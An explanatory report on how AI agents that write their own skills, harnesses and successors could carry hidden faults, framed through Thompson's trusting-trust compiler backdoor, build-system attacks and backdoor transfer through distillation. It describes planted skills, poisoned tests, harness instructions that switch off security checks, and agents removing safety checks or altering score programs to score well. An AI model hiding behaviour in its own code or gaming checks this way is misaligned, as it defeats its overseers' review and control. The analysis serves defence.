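# Integrity risks when AI agents write the code they will later run

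## What does it mean for an AI agent to run code it wrote itself?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and acts again, until the task ends or someone stops it. The model only takes in and produces text, so an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, opens files and starts programs. The harness holds the prompts (standing instructions sent to the model with each request), the tools, the memory and the loop. Fortune (2026) defines the harness in much the same way and adds guardrails, which limit what the model may do. A tool is one operation that the harness offers, such as searching the web or writing a file. The model requests it in text and the harness carries it out.

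An agent that can write files and run programs can also save a program it wrote and run it later, which spares it from working out the same procedure twice. But if the saved program has a fault, every later task that uses the program runs the bad code again, and the agent may build new code on top of it. Programmers have long known of a similar problem with compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run. A compromised compiler can insert a backdoor into its own next version.

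### How a skill gets into the library

A skill is a piece of code or instructions, stored in an agent's skill library, that the agent can load and use in later tasks. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T determines when the procedure has finished, and R is the name and parameters that an agent or another skill uses to call it. A tool, by contrast, performs one operation and makes no decisions. A plan serves one task and is not kept afterwards, and a memory of past events records what happened, not how to act. Because π may call other skills, many skills can depend on one stored procedure.

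The idea took its present form in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which set OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. Instead of pressing keys, GPT-4 wrote short programs, and the harness ran them in the game. One program it stored as a skill, craftStoneShovel(), is short enough to follow from start to finish.

The loop begins with retrieval. Given the task of making a stone shovel, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. The harness converts that draft and feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. It then fetches the five stored programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. GPT-4 receives those programs, the state of the game and some guidelines, including "Your function will be reused for building more complex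 functions". GPT-4 then writes a first version of the new program, and the harness runs it.

In the round Wang and colleagues print, the game's feedback showed that the shovel needed two more sticks and that the sticks needed two more planks. GPT-4 rewrote the function to count the sticks, make more from planks if there were too few, and cut wood if the planks also ran short. After each run, a second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic and judges from the task and the state of the game whether the agent has succeeded. If it has, the harness stores the program in the library, indexed by the embedding of a short description. If the agent has not succeeded after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

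From then on, the shovel function may reappear in the prompt for a later task, and GPT-4 can call it in one line. The critic will judge the outcome of that new task, but the loop has no separate step for rechecking the old function.

Storing code helped the agent solve new tasks. Wang and colleagues put it into a fresh world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not met before. It needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with its code library and 26 to 36 without it. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, an earlier agent program that had failed all four tasks without it, and AutoGPT then solved three of them at least once. Stored code can therefore benefit an agent that had no part in writing it, and presumably a flaw in the code could spread just as easily.

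Current products use a plainer format. A skill is usually a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which has a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent keeps the descriptions available and loads the rest when a task seems to need it. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) date the formal concept to October 2025, when Anthropic introduced it. They collected skills from GitHub, the main public host for code, partly by searching the folders that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use. Only 14.6% of the skills they studied contained scripts.

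Even if most skills are documentation, as that figure might suggest, they can still be dangerous. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Registry to Repository* that a person who meets an outdated instruction can notice the mismatch and work around it, whereas an agent may simply carry it out. It therefore makes sense to treat a skill's prose as code when assessing integrity, since an instruction to upload a folder has the same effect as a script that uploads it.

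### Skills, harness edits and successors

Adding a skill doesn't change the rest of the agent, so a flaw in the skill has no effect until a task leads the agent to load it.

An agent can also edit its own harness, which includes its prompts, its tools, the rule for retrieving skills, and the tests that a change must pass. A system built to do this is a self-modifying agent. The model usually stays fixed while the program around it changes. A bad edit to the harness affects far more tasks than a bad skill does, because the agent uses the harness for every task, including writing the next edit.

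The largest step is for an agent to produce a whole new agent. In *Code Is the Body*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) describe a system they built that separates this from self-editing. They call an agent's code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests its body, B. The operation evolve(B, c) → B′ takes a body and a reason for change, c, and yields a new version of the same body. The operation descend(B, m) → (B_d, S_d) takes a body and a mission, m, and yields a separate agent with its own history and a fresh private state, S_d, for credentials and memories. The model stays outside both operations, as a service that the owner can swap.

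Zhao and Zhao's program for creating descendants copies the parent's body, rewrites the parts that carry its identity, and runs the tests the child has inherited. If the tests fail, the program does not create the child. Their prototype produced a line of four agents, named Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch, with people deciding which changes to merge. It is a small demonstration by one team, mostly with simulated services, and Zhao and Zhao say that its records are not tamper-evident. Still, it shows an important feature of this process, which is that the tests that admit the child come from the parent, so the child inherits any gaps in them.

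### How much of this happens in 2026

Skills are now common. Huang and colleagues found 296,051 candidate skill files on GitHub in a search that ran to April 2026, and kept the 84,200 that had enough history to study. Gao and colleagues gathered 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a public registry, and another 23,199 from ordinary software projects. Of the skills that projects had copied from the registry, 53% never changed after adoption. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6% of Codex users use skills.

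It is much harder to tell how many of those skills agents wrote. The headline counts include files regardless of who wrote them, and a change filed under a developer's account may contain text that the developer typed or that an agent drafted. Some evidence suggests that agents were poor at writing skills early in 2026. In SkillsBench, a February 2026 benchmark cited by Jiang and colleagues, skills that people had curated raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents had generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Models have improved a good deal since then, so this result is weak evidence of how well agents write skills now.

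AI labs publish firmer numbers about their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports a similar share at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it.

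These figures cover authorship, which is a poor measure of independence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that AI research had not accelerated significantly end to end and that humans remained involved. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), quotes the same document as stating that agents write most production code and that people review changes before they go in. So an agent can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what the program should do and whether to accept it.

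Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems at odds with the October finding, though part of the difference may be in how the term is used. The article applies it to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which leaves room for a person to be involved at every step.

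Human review is the most strained part of this arrangement, and Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads each proposed change at the company before it merges. Anthropic estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This review is useful, but it means that versions of the same model now both write the code and check it.

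None of these percentages separates code that agents will later run as part of themselves, such as a change to an agent's harness, from other code, such as a billing page.

### Integrity, correctness and the identity of a file

Code has integrity when the version being run is what its approvers believe it to be, with no unapproved behaviour added. This differs from correctness, which means that the code does its job. Suppose craftStoneShovel() wastes half the planks it collects, and a reviewer misses the waste and accepts the code. The function is buggy, but its integrity is intact because the agent runs exactly what the reviewer approved. Now suppose a second version makes the shovel flawlessly but also sends the player's files to a stranger, which the reviewer never approved. This version lacks integrity, even though it would pass any test that checks only for a shovel, including a critic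 like Voyager's, which checks the state of the game.

The definition requires an approver, but when agents write their own code, it is uncertain who fills that role. In Zhao and Zhao's system, a person merges each change, so the code can be compared with what that person believed about it. In Voyager, the only approval comes from another copy of GPT-4, which judges the outcome but not the rest of what the program does. If nobody has looked at the code, we can still ask whether it changed after the agent stored it, but it is less clear what would make it the right code.

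Subversion is any change that adds unwanted behaviour to code, whether made by an outsider, by the agent itself or by accident. Explaining how people look for it requires a few terms from ordinary software.

Source code is the text that a programmer or an agent writes. For many programs, a compiler turns it into an executable, which is the form the machine runs. People review the source, so their review applies to what runs only to the extent that the executable matches the source. Many skills have no separate executable because an interpreter runs the script directly from its text and the model reads the prose.

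A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, produced by a standard calculation. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash, so two people can check that they have the same file by comparing hashes instead of sending the file. Zhao and Zhao use the version-control system Git, which identifies each saved state of a project by a hash. Their program records the parent's identifier in every descendant.

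A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular private key endorsed specific bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Hashes and signatures can show which file this is and who endorsed it, but not whether the file was sound when it was hashed or signed.

### Where the unwanted behaviour comes from

A planted skill is a malicious skill that an outsider has placed in a library the agent draws from. It does harm when the agent loads it. It may do more harm if the agent copies the harmful part into a skill it writes itself, because deleting the original would not remove the copy.

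An attacker can also compromise a self-improving agent through its tests. The agent keeps the versions that pass and discards the rest, so whoever controls the tests can influence what the agent becomes. If poisoned tests reward versions that have a weakness, or fail versions that lack one, the agent will write the flawed code itself, even if the tests contain no malicious code.

Pressure to score well can cause similar damage without an attacker. If an agent is instructed or trained to get a high score, the quickest way to do so may be to remove a slow safety check or alter the program that computes the score. The agent could do either without having any goal beyond a high score.

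The last possibility is that the model has an aim that conflicts with what its developers intended, and pursues it by hiding behaviour in code it expects to run later. Because the agent wrote the harmful code from the start, there is no intruder to find and no clean original to compare the file with. If the agent holds a signing key, the code's signature is also genuine.

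## How can a build tool hide a backdoor that its source code does not show?

A compiler turns the source code that people review into the executable that runs, so it can add a backdoor (a hidden way in for whoever knows about it) to a program whose source is clean. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the report that first described how such a backdoor could survive inside the compiler itself. Karger and Schell wrote the report in 1974 for the US Air Force, as part of an evaluation of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market.

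The report, which calls backdoors trap doors, compares two places to hide one. A trap door in the source code survives recompiling, but a careful reader might find it. Putting it in the executable instead keeps it out of the source, but recompiling the program removes it. Karger and Schell put a trap door into the executable of one Multics routine at MIT, then switched to another routine when they learned that an upcoming release would recompile the first. After they briefed Honeywell, the manufacturer, it recompiled the second routine too, and that trap door never reached other sites.

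A trap door in the compiler would not have this weakness. Most of the core of Multics was written in the language PL/I, so a subverted PL/I compiler could add a trap door to a core module each time it compiled one. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so the old version compiled each new one and could add the same hidden code to it. Karger and Schell did not build this trap door, but they estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they carried out, which took at most 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time in total.

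### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, read about the idea in an Air Force document and built it. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), explains the attack in three stages.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" starts with a puzzle from his college days, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. His solution stores most of the program's text in a string and prints that string twice, once as data and once as code. The two printouts together make up the whole source. The program also copies any extra code placed in the string.

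Next, Thompson shows how a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. C programmers use backslash codes for characters that don't print, such as \n for a new line. Suppose someone wants to add \v, for the vertical tab. The compiler's source needs a line that turns the code \v into the vertical tab's value, but that line can't use '\v' yet, because the existing compiler has no value for it and would reject the line as an error. So the programmer writes 11, the vertical tab's character code, then compiles and installs the result. The new compiler has a value for \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 with '\v' and compile again. The number is no longer in this part of the source, but every later compiler gets it from the executable that compiled it.

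The attack passes on hidden behaviour in the same way. Thompson added code to the compiler that matched a pattern in the source of login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When it found a match, the compiler produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have become suspicious, so he added a second piece of code that matched the source of the compiler itself. When that code found a match, the compiler used the self-reproducing trick to copy both pieces into the new compiler. Once he had compiled and installed the modified compiler, he could delete both pieces from the source.

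In a trusting-trust attack, a build tool inserts behaviour that does not appear in the source code into the programs it builds and into later copies of itself.

Thompson kept the code for almost fifty years. Russ Cox, who has worked on the Go language, asked him for it in 2023 and ran it on an emulator of an early Unix. His blog post *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) prints the full code, which is 99 lines plus a 20-line script. The hidden code edits source text as the compiler reads it. After a certain line in the login program, it adds instructions that accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. When it finds three particular lines of the compiler's source in order, it adds calls to itself and then a complete copy of itself at the end of the source.

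Cox's run produced three generations of the compiler:

| Generation | Source code of the compiler | Compiler that Cox used | Resulting executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains the hidden code | Clean | Infected, 12,918 bytes |
| 2 | Clean | Generation 1 | Infected, 12,918 bytes |
| 3 | Clean | Generation 2 | Infected, 12,918 bytes |

For comparison, a clean compiler builds a 10,724-byte executable from the clean source. Cox then installed the infected compiler, compiled login from its clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih".

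### Why reading the source and recompiling both fail

From generation 2 onwards, the source contains only what its authors intended, so reviewing it won't reveal the backdoor. Recompiling usually removes tampering from an executable, as Karger and Schell found at MIT, but here the infected tool does the recompiling and puts the hidden code back.

According to Wheeler's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, other obvious checks don't do much better. Many developers test a compiler by having it compile its own source, using the result to compile the same source again, and checking that the two outputs are identical. This catches many accidental errors, but an infected compiler can pass. In Cox's run, the third generation matched the second byte for byte.

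Ordinary testing is unlikely to help either, because an infected login program accepts the right passwords and rejects wrong ones, with a single exception that no tester would think to try. Reading the executable instead of the source is impractical because a modern compiler is far too large. The reader would also need other programs to display it, and Wheeler notes that Thompson had subverted one of these, the disassembler, which turns an executable into readable instructions. Switching to a language that runs without compiling does not avoid the problem, because its interpreter is itself a compiled executable.

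The infected compiler is about 2,000 bytes larger than the clean one, so anyone with a clean copy could compare the two and notice the difference. Size also caused trouble for Thompson's original. He arranged for another group at Bell Labs to obtain the compiler. Wheeler writes that the group never detected the attack. Cox, who compared several tellings of the story, concludes that the group noticed the compiler growing each time it compiled itself and eventually got back to a clean one. Both accounts can be true if the group noticed the growth but never found its cause, which is how Thompson remembers it. He told Cox that the growth was "just a bug" that added an extra byte each time, and the version Cox ran doesn't have it.

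The attack's weakness is that the hidden code has to recognise the source it is meant to alter. If a programmer had reworded the first of the three lines that Thompson's code matches in the compiler, the next compilation would have produced a clean compiler, and nobody would have known it had ever been infected. Wheeler calls this fragility but doesn't think defenders can count on it, since an attacker can use many different patterns so that some survive. Researchers have documented few working examples, so it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders would win in practice.

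Recompiling does help if it starts from a compiler that is not descended from the infected one. Go's developers build each version of their compiler with an earlier release, going back to a version written in C. Anyone can rebuild the later versions from that one, but they then depend on the C compiler they use. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, also uses a second compiler and compares the results.

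### The same attack without a compiler

Thompson remarked that he could have picked any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) carried out the attack with strip, a small utility that removes information finished programs don't need to run. Strip doesn't read source code or compile anything.

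They attacked NixOS, a Linux distribution, which is an operating system packaged with its programs. Building a distribution is circular because it takes a compiler to build a compiler. NixOS therefore starts with a seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler and strip. The build uses the seed to make new tools from source, then uses those to make further replacements. The seed can still affect the final tools, even though they don't refer to it when they run.

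Malka and colleagues suppose that an attacker can replace one program in the seed but can't change any source code or build instructions. They attached a small piece of hidden code to the seed's copy of strip. During the build, the compiler makes a new strip from clean source, and the old strip trims it, as it does almost every finished program. Just before the old strip does this, its hidden code copies itself into the new strip, which later does the same to its own replacement. Malka and colleagues call this path from one copy of a tool to the next the successor edge.

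A tool can spread an infection like this under three conditions. The build must rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before building the tool from source. That earlier copy must modify the newly built one. The modified copy must later do the same job, so that it can modify its own replacement.

Malka and colleagues checked nearly forty utilities that the NixOS build calls by name. They found that patchelf, which changes where a program looks for its libraries, meets all three conditions, as strip does. The copying tools install and cp could plausibly carry a backdoor too, depending on how each package uses them. Most others, such as make and tar, don't normally rewrite finished programs, so they have no opportunity to infect their successors.

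To measure how far the infection spread, the researchers made the hidden code print a fixed message whenever an infected program started outside a build. They then built the NixOS graphical installer, which includes 3,791 programs that a user can run from the command line. All of them printed the message except Firefox, whose build instructions skip the strip step. The infection reached programs written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go, because strip works on the finished program regardless of which compiler made it.

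Every package built successfully, and no functional test failed. The tests were fairly demanding, and included running a full virtual machine, operating graphical programs and installing NixOS from scratch, all with infected software. But they checked only whether the programs worked, and the hidden code was designed not to interfere with that. It stays silent during builds, and when an infected program starts, the hidden code runs first and then the original program runs as usual.

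This version of the attack is also much less fragile than Thompson's. The hidden code checks whether the file it sits in is named "strip", so the infection continues however much developers rewrite strip's source. Rebuilding everything from the same seed doesn't help either, because it produces the same infected programs, byte for byte.

The experiment starts after what may be the hardest step, getting a tampered program into the seed. An attacker might do that by breaking into the system that publishes the seed, or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new one. The prototype also handles only some kinds of executable, and other Linux distributions may not run strip by default. The prototype is easy to detect because it infects everything it can and announces itself. Malka and colleagues expect that a real attacker would avoid notice by passing the code only from one strip to the next,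 perhaps for years, until it reached the intended target. They did not test how well that would work.

### Attacks on real builds

Attackers rarely need anything this elaborate because, as Cox points out on research!rsc, there are far easier ways to compromise software before it reaches its users. Still, at least one virus has spread through builds.

The Induc virus targeted Delphi, a programming system for Windows. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* describes the version that came to light in 2009. When an infected program ran on a computer with Delphi installed, the virus copied the source of a standard library file, added its own code, and compiled the result to replace the original library. It then deleted the altered source. Every program the developer compiled after that contained the virus and could infect the computers of other Delphi developers who ran it.

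Induc had been circulating for about a year when a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified it on 12 August 2009. A week later, the antivirus company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs, according to eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*. They included the popular chat program QIP and the media player AIMP. Securelist also found the virus in programs for stealing bank details, whose developers had presumably compiled them on infected machines.

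Some integrity checks ended up protecting the virus. Security companies keep lists of programs they consider safe, and many infected programs were on those lists. Each time QIP started, it compared its own file with a stored checksum, which works much like a hash. The virus had got in during compilation, so the checksum was calculated from the infected version. When an antivirus program removed the virus, the check failed and QIP stopped working properly.

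Securelist says Induc went undetected for so long because it did nothing but spread, which gave antivirus software no suspicious behaviour to detect. Securelist also doubted that criminals would adopt the method. Two years later, Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, analysed a new version that downloaded other malware, including a password stealer. This version changed the source of a Delphi library, compiled it, and then restored the original text, so a developer who opened the file afterwards would find nothing wrong.

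Wheeler cites Induc as proof that attacks on compilers were no longer just academic. Induc differs slightly from Thompson's attack because it altered a library that goes into every Delphi program, not the compiler itself, and it spread to new machines when people ran infected software. A developer could therefore remove it by rebuilding from clean source with a clean copy of Delphi.

In the best-known attack on a build system, intruders used a non-reproducing tool to put a backdoor into Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The public learned of the backdoor in December 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the tool, which ran on SolarWinds' build machines. SecurityWeek reports that Sunspot waited until a build of Orion began, then swapped one source file for a version with the backdoor. When the build finished, it restored the original file, and it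 had safeguards to keep the build from failing, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

A reviewer who read Orion's stored source would have missed the backdoor, as with Thompson's compiler. But Sunspot inserted the backdoor into Orion, which, unlike the compiler, was not used to build its own next version. If SolarWinds had removed Sunspot from its build machines, the next build from the same source would have been clean.

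In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. According to Malka and colleagues, the attacker hid the harmful code among files used in the build, and the scripts that built the official release activated it. The compiler was sound, and cleaning up those files and scripts was enough to remove the backdoor. Xz is also one of the utilities in the NixOS seed that Malka and colleagues examined. They found that it couldn't carry an infection like strip's, because it processes archives and doesn't rewrite finished programs.

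Malicious code can also spread widely without going through a build tool. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 attacked npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It stole a maintainer's credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of that person's other packages. Malka and colleagues point out that each package carried the harmful code in source that anyone could read, and that rebuilding from the original source removed it.

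## How far does the compiler comparison hold for AI agents?

Like a compiler, an AI coding agent takes a description of a program and produces the program. The description, usually a task or specification in English, corresponds to the source code. The model and its harness correspond to the compiler, and the skill or new agent they write corresponds to the executable. An agent can also write its own replacement, as a compiler can compile its own next version, so a subverted agent might pass a hidden fault to its successors.

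Researchers have applied the comparison to different parts of an agent. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier apply it to the agent's memory in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). If someone slips a malicious instruction into a conversation and the agent later summarises that conversation to save space, the summary may still contain the instruction. Roesner and Kohno treat a harness that edits itself as the compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). The closest parallel is an experiment in which an agent wrote a complete new agent from a specification.

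### An agent that wrote its own replacement

A compiler is self-hosting once it can compile its own source code. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) reached the same milestone with a coding agent.

He first prompted a language model to write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. It covered the agent's command-line options, its handling of errors and long conversations, and its tool-calling loop. He gave the specification to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt "implement the spec in a single python file". Claude Code produced a working agent that needed no manual edits. He then gave the new agent the same specification and prompt, and it wrote a second agent.

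Monperrus describes these steps with a function F, which takes a specification and an agent and gives a program that satisfies the specification. If s is the specification, then:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a blog post about the experiment, he calls them "observationally equivalent", meaning that they pass the same tests, though their code may differ.

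The experiment used only one short specification and two generations. It also needed a recent model, because older or smaller ones wrote programs that didn't run or behaved incorrectly. The approach may work for larger programs, since the company StrongDM has published a specification about 38 times as long for others to build from. However, checking the result gets harder as the specification grows.

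The experiment shows that agent₀ was capable, but it does not rule out that agent₀ was compromised. Thompson's infected compiler also reproduced itself perfectly. If agent₀ had contained an instruction to add a backdoor to any agent it wrote, agent₁ could still have met every requirement in the specification.

The notation also leaves out the model. The file agent₀ is a Python program that sends requests to a model elsewhere. A fuller version would be agent₁ = F(s, agent₀, M, E), where M is the model and E is everything else the agent depends on as it runs. Monperrus warns that a compromise in the model's weights, the endpoint or the environment could spread silently through every agent built this way. Compromised weights, the numbers the model learned in training, might lead it to write flawed code. The endpoint is the web address that receives the agent's requests, and whoever controls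 it could alter the replies. In the environment, another program could change the new agent's file after agent₀ writes it, much as Sunspot changed Orion's source at SolarWinds.

He recommends pinning the model version, running the agent in a controlled build system and recording every step. Pinning would stop an unannounced update from changing the result, but it would also preserve any compromise already in the chosen version. He also recommends that people review the specification instead of every line of generated code. That saves effort, but reviewers would lose a good chance of catching a backdoor that agent₀ had added, because agent₁ is an ordinary Python file that a person can read.

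### Which parts of an agent can infect their replacements?

Malka and colleagues' three conditions for a self-spreading tool help to show how far the comparison holds. People must rely on a ready-made copy of the tool, that copy must alter its replacement, and the replacement must then do the same job.

A harness that edits itself meets all three. The agent starts with a harness that someone supplied, uses it to write the next version, and uses that version to write the one after. A bad instruction in the harness can therefore influence every later edit. The instruction doesn't need to copy itself to persist, because an edit usually leaves most of the old text in place.

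Roesner and Kohno got unsafe instructions into three such harnesses and found that the instructions survived further development against clean tests. They compare this to Thompson's compiler putting its backdoor back, but the cause seems to be different. The instructions stayed because the clean tests gave the agents no reason to remove them. If a person had deleted them, the agents would probably not have put them back.

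An agent that writes a new harness from a specification, as agent₀ did, doesn't inherit old text in this way. A fault would survive only if each agent wrote it into the next one, which is closer to what Thompson's compiler did.

An ordinary skill doesn't meet the conditions on its own. A program for making a stone shovel, for example, never touches another skill. But an agent writing a new skill may read an existing one as an example and copy a fault from it. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that agents copy from malicious skills planted in a library, even if they never run them. Since the skill's own code doesn't do the copying, a fault spreads only if the model copies it and a later task retrieves the copy.

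Some tools do build other tools. Monperrus made a "seed agent" that starts with a single tool, create_tool, which adds new Python functions to the agent's current session. When he asked it to count the public functions in a software package, it first made tools for finding the package, listing folders and counting lines. If create_tool were compromised, it could add code to every tool it made. If the agent also used create_tool to make the next version of create_tool, and kept that version for later sessions, the setup would meet all three conditions.

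In most self-modifying agents the model stays fixed, so its weights have no successor that could inherit a fault. The model could still add the same fault to every version of the harness, because it writes them all. Model weights have a successor only when a developer uses one model's output to train another.

| Part of the agent | Do people rely on a ready-made copy? | Does it alter its replacement? | Does the replacement do the same job? |
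|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill | Yes, if it comes from a shared library | Only if the model copies from it | Only if a later task retrieves the copy |
| Tool that makes tools | Yes | If the agent uses it to make its replacement | If the agent keeps the replacement |
| Self-editing harness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of a fixed model | Yes | It has no replacement | It has no replacement |
| Weights of a model that helps to train another | Yes | Yes, through the training data | If the new model helps to train another |

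### Where agents differ from compilers

Thompson's backdoor was invisible in the source code, but a fault in a skill or harness is usually in text that anyone can read. In some of Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the harness contained a plain-English instruction for the model to switch off a security check. A careful reviewer could have spotted this, but one of the systems they attacked had a committee of three AI reviewers, which approved the change because it raised the test score.

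Automatic scanners can also miss faults that are readable in the code. Wu and colleagues tested four detectors on the malicious skills that agents had written. The best one caught 85% of them, but changing one line of the malicious code reduced that to 7%.

Agents also copy faults less reliably than Thompson's compiler, which inserted its backdoor every time it recognised its target. If a fault has a 90% chance of being carried over at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of surviving ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A single line of agents would therefore tend to lose the fault over time, unless something favoured it, such as a test that rewards it.

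In a skill library, one bad skill can lead to several copies, so the fault can spread even if many attempts at copying fail. Wu and colleagues estimate the average number of new bad skills that each existing one produces per round as ρ = c × q × φ, where q is how often tasks retrieve the skill in a round, c is the chance that the agent copies it after retrieving it, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. Bad skills tend to multiply if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, if tasks retrieve a bad skill three times in a round, the agent copies it half the time, and 80% of the copies stay, ρ is 1.2. The formula is only a rough guide, and it wrongly predicted lasting spread for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose copies crowded each other out of the search results.

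In another respect, agents may be better at spreading a fault than Thompson's compiler was. His hidden code had to match exact lines of source, but a model can recognise a login program or an agent's harness from what it does, however it is written. A model can also reproduce what code does without copying its text. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the unwanted behaviour began as a requirement in the tests, became an English instruction in the harness, and ended up as Python code in the agent's later work.

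A hash can't connect those forms, because it identifies bytes, not meaning. Raghavan and Schneier ask, "How do you sign semantics?" One reader replied under their essay on Schneier on Security that, for programs, a person can state the intended meaning formally and have a theorem prover check the code against it. That check covers only what someone has stated formally, and most agents work from ordinary English.

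A compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source code, so a compiled login program that accepts an extra password clearly departs from the source. But many different programs could satisfy Monperrus's English specification, including one that also sends the user's credentials to a stranger, unless the specification rules that out. He advises treating anything the specification doesn't describe as deliberately undefined, so the extra behaviour would break no rule.

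To find ambiguities, he suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave. This comparison could easily miss a backdoor that waits for a secret trigger. He also suggests checking whether the specification describes each tool call, external request and error condition in the generated code. He intends this check to find gaps in the specification, but it could also reveal behaviour that nobody approved.

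### Weights are the part nobody can read

A model's weights are often billions of numbers, which nobody can review line by line like a program. Scanning the file doesn't solve this. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that scanners check for malicious code that runs when the model loads, but don't check how the model behaves afterwards.

Weights can pass on traits through distillation, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's output. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which teachers with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, generated lists of numbers. Students trained on the numbers picked up the trait. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and that the mechanism is still unclear.

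Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the experiment to ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each trained model then produced the numbers used to train the next one.

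Researchers ran three of these teacher-student chains and asked each model questions about choosing an animal. The owl-trained teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-trained teachers. They then measured how each tenth-generation model differed internally from the original model and added that difference to the original. At the strongest setting, again without the system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in about 19% of answers across the three chains.

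This resembles Thompson's attack in that inspecting the training data wouldn't reveal the trait, but unlike his backdoor, the trait weakened over the generations. The setup was also narrow, with one harmless trait, one small model, and the same starting point for every generation. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, where few answers passed the filter, the trait disappeared.

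A backdoor is harder to pass from one model to another than a general preference, because it affects behavior only when a trigger appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a backdoor affecting refusals passed weakly or not at all when the student model was trained only on the teacher model's text. It could pass much more strongly when the student was also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words.

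*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors passed most strongly from teacher to student when the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each word. It also found substantial transfer through text alone. The disagreement likely arises because a few of the training prompts contained the trigger, so the teacher's text showed the hidden behaviour.

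Agents add another route for compromise if developers train new models on records of the agents' work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers a compromised web page that leads a teacher agent to produce bad examples, which enter another model's training data. It also considers the risk that later training on clean data won't remove an existing backdoor.

### Which lessons carry over?

Thompson's warning applies almost unchanged to model weights. If a model tends to add a backdoor, reading the specification won't reveal it, and rebuilding the harness with the same model may reintroduce it. But people can still read the code the model writes, which is much easier than reading a compiler's executable.

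Whether the compiler comparison holds for a harness depends on how the agent makes the next version. If the agent edits the old text, people can delete the fault or go back to an earlier version. Roesner and Kohno's agents wrote safe code when they started from the original harness and developed against clean tests. If a subverted agent writes each new harness from a specification, people would have to replace the agent, because it may add the fault again even after they clean its latest output.

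Skills are the least like Thompson's compiler. Their faults are in files that people can read. If the model and harness are sound, deleting every bad copy, including any the agent wrote under new names, removes the problem.

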